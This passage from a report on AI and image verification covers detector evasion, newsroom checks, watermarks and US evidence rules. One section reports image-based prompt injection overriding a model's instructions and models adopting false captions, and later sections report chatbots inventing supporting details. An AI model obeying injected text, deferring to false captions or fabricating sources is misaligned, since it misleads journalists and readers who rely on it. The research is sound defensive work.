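| DRCT-ConvB (detector) | 94% | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| AIDE (detector) | 79% | 76% | 79% | 83% |
| SAFE (detector) | 98% | 2% | 88% | 99% |
| People, everyday scenes | 65% | 42% | 82% | 84% |
| People, news-type scenes | 46% | 29% | 84% | 65% |

SAFE was the best of the 17 detectors at catching fakes in the original files, but it became nearly useless after recapture. AIDE's performance hardly changed. Li and colleagues think this is because AIDE partly relies on the content of the picture, which survives a second photograph better than fine pixel detail does. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) supports this explanation. On the same recaptured pictures, a simple classifier built on a large general vision model was right about 72% of the time, while the accuracy of DDA, a specialised detector, fell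 to 29.8%.

The multimodal models in the table are old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. But newer models also did worse on forged documents that looked like photos of a screen.

After people saw a few labelled examples, the share of recaptured fakes they detected rose from 42% to 63% for everyday scenes and from 29% to 38% for news-type scenes. Practice on the 120 pictures in the first round may explain part of the gain.

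Recapture does much less harm to the geometric tests. Apart from lens distortion, photographing a flat print keeps straight lines straight and preserves whether they meet at a single point, so a shadow that was impossible in the print is still impossible in the new photograph. The principal point computed from the pictured scene usually moves unless the camera faces the print squarely, so a shifted principal point is one possible sign of recapture.

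### Small changes that flip a detector

A deceiver can also make small, calculated changes to a picture's pixels that push a signal-based detector towards the wrong answer about the picture's origin. These changes leave the shadows and edges where they were, so an analyst who measures them gets the same result as before.

Researchers have shown for years that deliberately altered pictures can fool detectors. In 2020 Carlini and Farid lowered one detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 when they had full access to it, and to 0.22 when they didn't. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested newer detectors. They altered pictures to mislead seven detectors at once, then tried the pictures on five others that they hadn't used to compute the changes. No colour value changed by more than 16 steps out of 255.

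| Detector | AUC on unchanged pictures | AUC on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the authentic picture as more likely to be fake than the generated one. This can happen because Eddoubi and colleagues altered the authentic pictures too. Someone could therefore use the same technique to discredit an authentic photo.

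In a trial on the original seven detectors, the computed changes lowered the AUC by 65% to 87%, while random noise of the same size lowered it by 10% to 16%, so ordinary damage doesn't explain these results. The alteration also worked on a fake picture that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. Sightengine's commercial detector rated the unaltered picture as fake with 70% confidence and the altered one as real with 91% confidence.

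The test is harsh in one respect, because the altered pictures didn't go through the compression that a social platform would apply. Eddoubi and colleagues also don't describe the changes as invisible. With changes half as large, OmniAID's AUC was 0.29 and DDA's was 0.52.

### Text that sways a model

Multimodal models can read text in a picture, so a deceiver can also influence them with words. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that text hidden in a picture could override the instructions of the older model GPT-4-turbo in up to 64% of attempts. If this works, the deceiver can influence the answer to any of the three questions.

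A caption can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In September 2026, Lai and Huang, in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, reported an experiment on this, which they call contextual sycophancy. They used 499 generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. Each came with a question about the scene and a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. They tried several remedies:

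- **A firmer instruction.** The prompt told the model more strongly to trust the picture over the text.
- **Two steps.** The model first described the picture, then made a second call to weigh that description against the text and answer.
- **Two steps with the text withheld.** The model didn't see the text until the second step.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Picture only | With false text | Firmer instruction | Two steps | Two steps, text withheld |
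|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92% of cases, but in only 8.4% when it described the picture before it was given the text. The step after this description also matters, because GPT-5.1 scored only 49.7% when Lai and Huang used the description directly as the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score to 48.1% but lowered Gemini's from 66.7% to 46.2%.

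The collapse occurred only in GPT-5.1. The other five models did better with the false text than with the picture alone. Even a false sentence can help a model work out what kind of thing the question is about. The prompt with the text also told the models to prioritize the picture, which may account for some of the gain.

The wording of the false text matters too. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. When Yang and colleagues put a misleading description before their questions, the average true-or-false score fell only slightly, from 64% to 62% for closed models and from 56% to 53% for open ones. A single test with one set of captions therefore can't establish how easily text sways a model.

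The original false text also lowered GPT-5.1's score on 499 ordinary photos, from 64.0% to 39.1%. Lai and Huang cite related research on leading questions, where the misleading words are in the question itself.

These questions all concern what a picture shows, so the results bear most directly on whether a claim is true. The remedy can also mislead the model when the picture itself is deceptive. If an honest witness writes that the beer can was close to the camera, a model that always favours its first impression may dismiss the explanation. Lai and Huang warn against applying their rule to deceptive images. The two steps would be safer if the model described the picture without the caption and any mismatch with the caption were treated as a reason to investigate.

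### What extra views and depth are worth

A second view can resolve the ambiguity that forced perspective depends on. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth Z shifts by fb/Z in the picture, where f is the focal length. If f is 1,000 pixels and b is 10 centimetres, the toy car at 1 metre shifts by 100 pixels and the real car at 20 metres shifts by 5. In the Ames room, moving the camera 1 metre to the right puts the false corner at −625 pixels, while the corner of a rectangular room would be at −750.

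Models don't always benefit from a second view as much as the geometry allows. Dan also tested a view from a second camera, using 465 statements that had the same answer from both positions. The gap between easy and misleading items was 3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 for Gemini, down from 21 and 25 with the first view, but it was still 30 for GPT-5.5. What counted as misleading depended on the second camera's view, so these figures are a weak guide to how well a model combines two photos. Specialised software isn't reliable enough either. DEFECt3R, the view-comparison program described earlier, raised far too many false alarms.

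Depth measurements help more if software first turns them into a layout. Dan gave the models the same scenes with different extra information:

| Model | Picture only | With a depth map | With depths as numbers | With a map from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 80% | 84% | 92% |

When given a precise definition of each relation and error-free coordinates from the 3D program, all three models were right at least 99% of the time. A real depth sensor is less exact, and Yin and colleagues found that a mirror can cause false readings.

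A depth sensor should also reveal a photographed screen, because the screen is flat whatever it displays. Video offers a similar check, because near objects in a real room shift against the background as the camera moves, while objects in a picture on a screen keep their positions relative to one another.

### Fresh photos and hidden tests

A shop can also ask for a new photo with an unpredictable element, such as a handwritten code next to the tear. This rules out an unaltered picture copied from the web or made in advance, but an image generator can add a handwritten code to an existing picture in seconds. There seem to be no published measurements of how much fraud this check prevents. A photo from a specified new angle is harder to fake because it has to match the first one in three dimensions. On a live call, the claimant also has to respond while the adjuster watches.

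Keeping the detector secret gives only limited protection. When Eddoubi and colleagues had full access to a detector, they reduced the AUC of each of the seven to 0.05 or less. When they used only the other six to attack it, its AUC still fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Changes computed against a single detector always left at least one other almost unaffected, so a forger who guesses the wrong type of detector may fail. Attacking several types at once largely removed that protection.

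Hidden tests are more useful for finding what a judge misses. A shop could mix known fakes, recaptured pictures and staged scenes into its ordinary cases and count how many the judge misses. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend concluding from their own test only that a detector that fails is vulnerable, because one that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

None of these checks would catch the customer who cut the sheets with scissors. Extra photos, a depth sensor and a live call would all confirm that the tear is real, but the shop would still have to find out who made it.

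## Can newsrooms rely on AI to verify pictures?

Like the shop with the torn sheets, a newsroom that receives a dramatic picture needs to know whether the claim made about it is true, and examining the pixels answers only part of that question. Journalists who verify pictures therefore tend to examine the pixels last. They first look for the earliest copy, then work out where and when the scene took place, then contact whoever took or posted the picture.

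### How a verification desk works

In May 2026, people shared a picture of an enormous crowd as a photo of Unite the Kingdom, a British protest march on 16 May. Others said it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. In *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported finding copies of the picture from February, so it couldn't show either event. Full Fact then found Google's SynthID watermark, which meant that Google's AI tools had made or edited the picture.

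The February date would refute the claim even if a camera had taken the picture. The watermark is evidence of the picture's origin, but on its own it would not have ruled out that someone had edited a real photo of the march.

| Step | Mainly bears on | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | Claim | Image search finds matching pictures |
| Locate the scene | Claim | A model reads signs, translates them and suggests places to check |
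| Date the scene | Claim | A model suggests clues, such as a shop front that has since changed |
| Contact the source | Claim and origin | Translation |
| Examine the file and the pixels | Origin | Watermark checks and detectors |

Shadows can help date a picture as well as test its consistency. If a post of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun's elevation e satisfies tan e = h/s. In London the midday sun is about 57 degrees above the horizon in mid-May, but only about 15 degrees on the shortest day of the year. A two-metre post therefore casts a midday shadow of about 1.3 metres in mid-May and more than 7 metres on the shortest day. If the post's shadow is two metres long, the sun is at 45 degrees, so the picture can't show London in December at any hour. The formula uses lengths on the ground, so the journalist has to correct measurements taken from the picture for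 perspective first.

Contacting the source can settle questions that no measurement can. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examined a picture shared by John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party. News agency photos showed a very similar scene, but with a darker billboard and legible signs. The party said it had quickly edited its picture to bring out the billboard, which bright sunlight had obscured, and that the people were "100% real". When asked whether it had used AI, the party didn't answer directly. The picture was edited, but the press call it showed had taken place.

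Newsrooms sometimes publish pictures without first checking them with AI tools. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) reports that the MailOnline, Daily Express, Mirror, Sun and Times published pictures of an earthquake that AI had very likely made or edited. Four of the five credited the social network X, where the pictures circulated, rather than whoever took them. All five removed the pictures after Full Fact got in touch. Google's image search tool, Lens, labelled both pictures as made with Google AI. A check like this takes seconds, so there is little reason to leave it until last, but newsrooms still need to do other checks if it finds nothing.

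Neither approach is enough alone. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises Columbia Journalism Review interviews with visual investigators. One of them, Henk van Ess, described pictures that are authentic except for one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Such a picture can pass checks of its location and date. The controlled tests showed that detectors also struggle with small edits, so an editor may need another photo of the same soldier to check the badge.

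Authentic footage can be hard to interpret too. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City in October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press later amended its investigation when new videos came out. The organisations disagreed about what had happened, so a perfect test of the footage's authenticity would not have resolved the dispute.

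### What chatbots get wrong about news pictures

Many readers, and some journalists under time pressure, skip these steps and ask a chatbot. In February 2026, Full Fact started testing the answers chatbots give. Just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot on X.

Full Fact reported in August that it had found 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication and six after. Of the 33, six concerned claims that didn't depend on a picture. The other 27 fall into these groups:

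| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted an edited or generated picture or video as real | 14 |
| Gave a picture or video the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Took fiction for news footage | 2 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 |

ChatGPT described both works of fiction, a video game and an Egyptian television series, as real military footage. Even a perfect detector of AI images would not have prevented these two errors or the ten misplaced pictures.

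Full Fact counted only the mistakes and chose claims that were already circulating and suspect, so these numbers aren't error rates. A case can also involve several chatbots. Grok was among those that got it wrong in 13 of the 14 cases of accepted fakes, so that row reflects Grok more than chatbots in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, appears in seven of the 27 cases. It accepted a fake in only one of them, a picture of a moon crater with the Earth behind it. In most of the others, it got the event or place wrong.

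In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error by calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The footage was circulating with a false caption. A user who trusted Gemini would have been right to reject the caption, but for the wrong reason, and anyone who found the original video could then have used it to discredit the correction. Gemini repeated the error after Full Fact published the true explanation.

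During the war between Israel and Iran, the chatbots also misidentified unrelated fires as attacks. Grok described a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv and named an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street, all of them wrong. Such details make an answer sound researched, but a journalist can check them. Comparing the clip with pictures of the street would expose the mistake.

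The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures. The links matter because a chatbot that can't open a post has to guess from the words, so some of these errors may have occurred because the chatbot never saw the picture. This could explain why ChatGPT described a generated picture of a political rally as a car boot sale.

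Google said that the trial used out-of-date models, and that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the corrections were already online. Full Fact had previously seen chatbots change their answers and cite its articles. A retest after publication therefore measures how well a chatbot finds a fact check, but a newsroom covering breaking news needs to know how well the chatbot performs before a fact check exists.

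Similar problems appeared before and after the trial. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes at least ten misleading clips, including some from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, that Google's AI summaries failed to identify as misleading. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots in autumn 2026 about a generated picture of Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at a state dinner. Grok's answer was that the picture was authentic. Microsoft's Copilot gave an answer much more useful to a newsroom, that there wasn't enough evidence either way.

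Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That is a large share for such a new technology, but the rest of the work involves other kinds of falsehood, including old footage, edited pictures and false claims with no picture.

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record or a watermark is better evidence of a picture's origin than a chatbot's impression. The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records are also called Content Credentials.

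When a camera that supports the C2PA standard saves a photo, it computes a hash of the image data and stores it in a record with details such as the time and the device. It then signs the record with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. To check the record, software uses the matching public key to verify the signature and a certificate to identify the key's owner. It then recomputes the hash from the picture. If anyone has changed the image data since the signing, the two hashes differ and the check fails. Editing programs that support C2PA can add signed entries to the record describing their changes.

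A valid record shows who signed the statements and that the picture hasn't changed since they were signed, but the statements can still be wrong. For example, a camera whose clock is a day off will sign the wrong date, and the record will still pass the check.

Records are also easy to lose. They are stored in the picture's file, and a screenshot makes a new file without them. Some platforms strip such data when a user uploads a photo. A missing record is therefore normal, and is almost no help in judging whether a picture is real. Farid describes a way to reconnect a picture with its record. The creator computes a fingerprint from the picture's content and stores it in a secure ledger, and software can later compare a circulating copy with the ledger. This works only for pictures that somebody registered.

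### How a watermark survives damage

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive the loss of the file's other data. In Farid's simplified example, the generator gives every tenth pixel an even colour value. Suppose a picture has 10,000 such pixels. In an unmarked picture, about half of them would be even by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

If compression scrambles most of the marked pixels but leaves 6,000 of them even, the count is still 1,000, or 20 standard deviations, above the expected 5,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But if someone uses the tool to change only a small area with 100 marked pixels, the standard deviation is 5. Sixty even values are then only two standard deviations above the expected 50, which happens by chance fairly often.

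Resizing would break this toy version because it moves the pixels. Practical watermarks use sturdier patterns but have the same limit for small areas. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits are too small for SynthID to label, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

SynthID is the most widely used watermark of this kind. The Next Web reported that it survives screenshots, resizing and compression. Its article *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the mark exposed a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell after people had shared screenshots of it on several platforms. SynthID can also identify pictures from other companies' tools. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced a false picture of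 the British home secretary to OpenAI.

The mark isn't permanent, though. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns in a guide for journalists that people have built tools they claim can remove it. Repainting a picture with a second generator might also remove it, as the last section described.

### Who has adopted them

Camera makers have been slow to adopt signing. In 2023, Leica released the first camera that signs its photos. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added signing to some models, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. Most bystander pictures that reach newsrooms still come from devices or apps that don't sign them.

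Companies that make image generators have moved faster to mark their pictures. Google had marked more than 20 billion items with SynthID by the time it let the public check for the mark in its Gemini app, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its pictures in May 2026, alongside C2PA records. Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted SynthID, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will work with Apple's models "soon".

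Checking has become easier too. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can test a picture or video for the mark. A news report on Google's plans describes similar checks in Google Search and the Chrome browser for images, which also look for C2PA records. Meta has its own detection software, but a Reuters investigation cited by Novak found that it sometimes misses pictures from Meta's own tools.

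The gaps matter because a forger can choose which image generator to use. Novak used Grok to make a fake picture of Donald Trump on a golf course and submitted it to Google's new site. The site correctly reported no SynthID, with a note that a company outside the partnership might have generated the picture.

Suppose an editor thinks a picture is equally likely to be authentic or generated, and half of all generated pictures carry a mark that the site can find. A result of "not detected" is then twice as likely for an authentic picture as for a generated one, so it raises the chance that the picture is authentic from 50% to 67%. If the forger deliberately avoided the partners' tools, a fake would always return "not detected" too, and the chance would stay at 50%.

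Neither technology tests whether a scene was staged. If the Egyptian television series had used cameras that sign every frame, the scene that fooled ChatGPT would have carried valid signatures even though the soldier was an actor.

### Five politicians' photos

A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool was used on the picture, but it can be misleading about what the tool did. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

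The detector looks for SynthID's hidden pattern. It doesn't judge whether the people look real or the shadows are consistent. Google's tools add the same pattern whether they create a whole picture or change part of a photo. For example, Google Photos adds it when a user edits a photo with Reimagine, which alters parts of the photo from a text description. If an assistant uses such a tool to tidy the background of a real photo of a politician, the detector can find the mark and return "made or edited" even though everyone in the picture was really there.

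This mechanism would also let a politician deny the edit in good faith, since the person who posts a photo often isn't the one who prepared it. But it is only one possible explanation for the five cases. The detector could have found a pattern where there was none, and a denial doesn't prove that a picture is unedited. To tell these explanations apart, an editor could ask for the original camera file and run the same check on it. If the original has no mark and the posted version does, the mark was added during editing.

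"Made or edited" can describe a picture of an invented event or a real photo with a brightened billboard, but readers may assume the first. Suppose political offices post 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are entirely generated and 50 are real photos lightly retouched with a tool that adds the mark. A perfect detector would flag all 60, even though 50 of them show real events. More specific results would help. According to Digital Camera World, SynthID's detector can indicate which parts of a picture are most likely to carry the mark, so an editor could see whether it is probably confined to the sky or covers a politician's face.

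### When a chatbot reports the result

A chatbot that passes on a detector's result can add errors of its own. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) tested this with Gemini for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. He generated a picture of a robot, photographed a person, and made a short video of each. In four separate chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Every time, Gemini repeated the result for the first file. As a result, a generated video appeared to have no watermark when it followed an authentic photo, and an authentic photo appeared to have one when it followed a generated picture.

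Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and the site's own tests supported this. Before the fix, an editor who checked a batch of pictures in one chat could have got most of them wrong even if the watermark was working properly. Starting a new chat for each picture avoided the problem.

Asking again can also produce a different answer. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photo of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the picture, the first answer was that it contained markers of Google's AI tools, the second was that it was authentic, and the third was that Google's AI had not made it.

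Even a correct result can come with a made-up explanation. Novak had used Gemini to make another picture of Trump on a golf course, with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as generated or edited, but added that somebody had inserted Grimace into a real photo from March 2024. Novak could find no such photo, and Gemini's link led to a picture of Trump and Paxton shaking hands. A reporter who repeated this explanation would have published a false claim about a real meeting. A separate website for the detector, like the one Google has now opened, removes this risk because it returns only the result of the check.

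### The cost of doubting a real picture

A newsroom that publishes a fake picture has to correct it in public, but one that wrongly rejects a real picture may never find out. The people who filmed an attack or abuse then lose their evidence, and anyone who wants to deny what happened can cite the rejection.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, describes such a case. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, a video showed him in a café. Users uploaded it to the commercial detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts presented the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed. Other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. Someone had apparently blurred the background with a filter or light edit, which seems to have triggered the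 detector.

In the controlled test described earlier, Hive had flagged fewer than 1% of the authentic documents and screenshots. But a false alarm rate measured on untouched files may not hold for filtered ones. A detector that flags a filtered video may be right that it was edited, but this case shows how easily people take "edited" to mean that the event never happened. The 96.9% figure made the mistake look precise, although it was the software's output and not the chance that Netanyahu was dead.

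Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from general doubt. Someone caught on video can claim that the video is AI-generated, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today (2026), only 3% of people in Britain found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated.

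Wrongly doubting a real picture does more harm when there is little other evidence. Abu-Fadel reports that investigators have far less footage from Iran and Gaza than they had from Syria and Ukraine, and that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Wrongly doubting one of twenty videos of an explosion changes little, but doubting the only video can keep the event out of the news.

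A newsroom can reduce this harm by reporting exactly what it knows. An editor who has only a detector's flag has grounds to say "We could not confirm where this was filmed", but not "This is fake". If the picture turns out to be real, the newsroom can publish images of the matching café tables or street corners next to it, so that sceptics can compare them without trusting the newsroom or the software.

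## What weight can courts give an AI verdict on a picture?

A court has to decide a case with whatever evidence it has, whereas a newsroom can decline to publish a picture it can't confirm. A party may offer a photo of a dented car that may be AI-generated, or may offer an AI detector's verdict that the dent is fake. American courts apply a loose test to the picture and a much stricter one to an expert's opinion about it. Neither test neatly fits a software verdict offered without an expert.

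### How a photograph gets into evidence

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photo is what the party says it is. A witness who knows the scene can usually provide that evidence, for example by testifying that the photo shows a junction just after a crash. The other side can still argue that the photo is fake, and the jury decides how much weight to give the photo.

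Whether a picture is authentic under this rule therefore depends on what the party says it is. An unaltered photo of last year's flood is not authentic if a party offers it as a photo of this year's, and a generated image can be authentic if the party offers it as a generated image. A detector addresses only the picture's origin, while the rule is mainly about the party's claim.

The Iowa Supreme Court applied a similar state rule in October 2026, in State v. Amyda (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and couldn't establish the file's history. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings, but offered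 no evidence that anyone had manipulated this one. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough and that speculation about AI didn't raise a genuine question of authenticity.

Federal courts have also stopped lawyers from spreading general doubt. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites a 2019 case in which the defence wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. The trial judge excluded the demonstration, and an appeals court agreed, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. (Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules.)

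### How a court tests an expert's method

Rule 702 requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the opinion will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. Some states, including New York, mainly consider the last factor.

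No published ruling seems to have compared the shadow test with a multimodal model on these points, but the evidence so far suggests how they would do:

| Question | Shadow test | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state its assumptions? | Yes: one dominant light, and shadows matched to the right objects | No, and the reasons it gives may not be what decided the verdict |
| Can someone else repeat it? | Yes, from the analyst's marks | Only with the same model version, settings and prompt |
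| Does it have a known error rate? | In simulations, but not for human analysts | On particular test sets, with large differences between generators |
| Can others examine how it works? | Yes, the method is public | Only partly, because companies keep many training details private |

The shadow test is well suited to cross-examination because an opposing expert can point to one wedge, argue that it belongs to a different object, and recompute the result. But nobody has measured how often trained analysts wrongly report an inconsistency in an authentic photo. Kee and colleagues' trial of five people was too small to establish that rate.

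Filling this gap would not take many photos. If analysts examined 59 authentic photos without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 5%, because a method with a 5% rate would produce no false alarms on 59 photos less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 photos without a false alarm.

Researchers have tested multimodal models on thousands of pictures, but the results vary too much to give one error rate. On average, the four models that Tan and colleagues tested caught 98% of the fakes from one generator but only 6% of those from another. A court may not know whether a generator made the disputed picture, or which one.

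An expert could partly solve this by testing the model on photos like the disputed one. If the dispute is about a photo of a dented car, the expert could keep the model version and prompt constant and run several hundred authentic photos of dented cars through the model, each compressed in the same way as the disputed photo. This would give a false alarm rate relevant to the case. The detection rate would remain uncertain, because a forger might have used a generator that the expert didn't test.

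A judge would therefore probably find the shadow test easier to admit, but its result supports only limited testimony. An expert who finds a violation can say that these shadows can't come from one light. Finding no violation wouldn't let the expert say that a camera took the picture.

### When nobody can explain the verdict

Suppose an office manager uploads the photo of the dented car to a chatbot and brings the printed answer to court. If an expert relied on that answer, Rule 702 would apply, and the other side could question the expert about it. This can go badly for the expert, as in the multimillion-dollar lawsuit described in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, where a witness had used ChatGPT to help write his report. But if the manager simply "pressed the button", as Furman's report puts it, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. A separate rule lets a party authenticate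 computer output with a written certificate, but the certificate proves only where the output came from, not that it is right.

Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments", as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

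The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The critics made several arguments:

- **It is redundant.** The American Bar Association argued that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports.
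- **It is too broad.** WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that "machine-generated" taken literally includes any computer printout.
- **It is premature.** One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering generative AI conclusions without an expert.
- **It could backfire.** Some critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert.

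Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered the last objection by writing that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A search of published decisions could easily miss such cases because many trial rulings never appear in a database.

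The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The office manager's printout would fail nearly all of these checks.

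The committee decided to consult technical experts before seeking more public comment on the redrafted rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole effort on AI evidence. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027.

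A judge could also consider an AI detector's result in a hearing even if the jury could never see it. When a judge decides a preliminary question, such as whether evidence is admissible, Rule 104(a) exempts the judge from most of the other evidence rules. Proposed Rule 707 would do little to control this use.

### How fabrications have come to light

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a 2025 housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video supposedly showing a real witness. Tan and colleagues count it among the earliest documented court cases of AI-generated evidence. According to NBC News, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's voice was disjointed and monotone, her face was fuzzy and emotionless, and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider,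 arguing that she had suspected but not proved that AI made the video, and she refused.

The judge appears to have identified the fake by watching the video, and NBC's account doesn't mention any detection software. The faults she noticed are typical of a weak generator. A better one might have produced a witness with a normal voice and face, and the judge would then have needed some other way to identify the fake, such as asking the real person.

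*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the informant was convicted of obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

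The rules committee learned of the Texas case from a judge's answer to a survey. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had asked federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged a photo, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said yes, most of them only once. Challenges were rare, but the survey couldn't measure how many fakes went unchallenged. It also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes. A Virginia state judge quoted by Law.com called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

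### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has also drafted an amendment, Rule 901(c), that would raise the standard for a picture when there is good reason to doubt it. It works in two steps:

1. The party challenging the picture must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the picture must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

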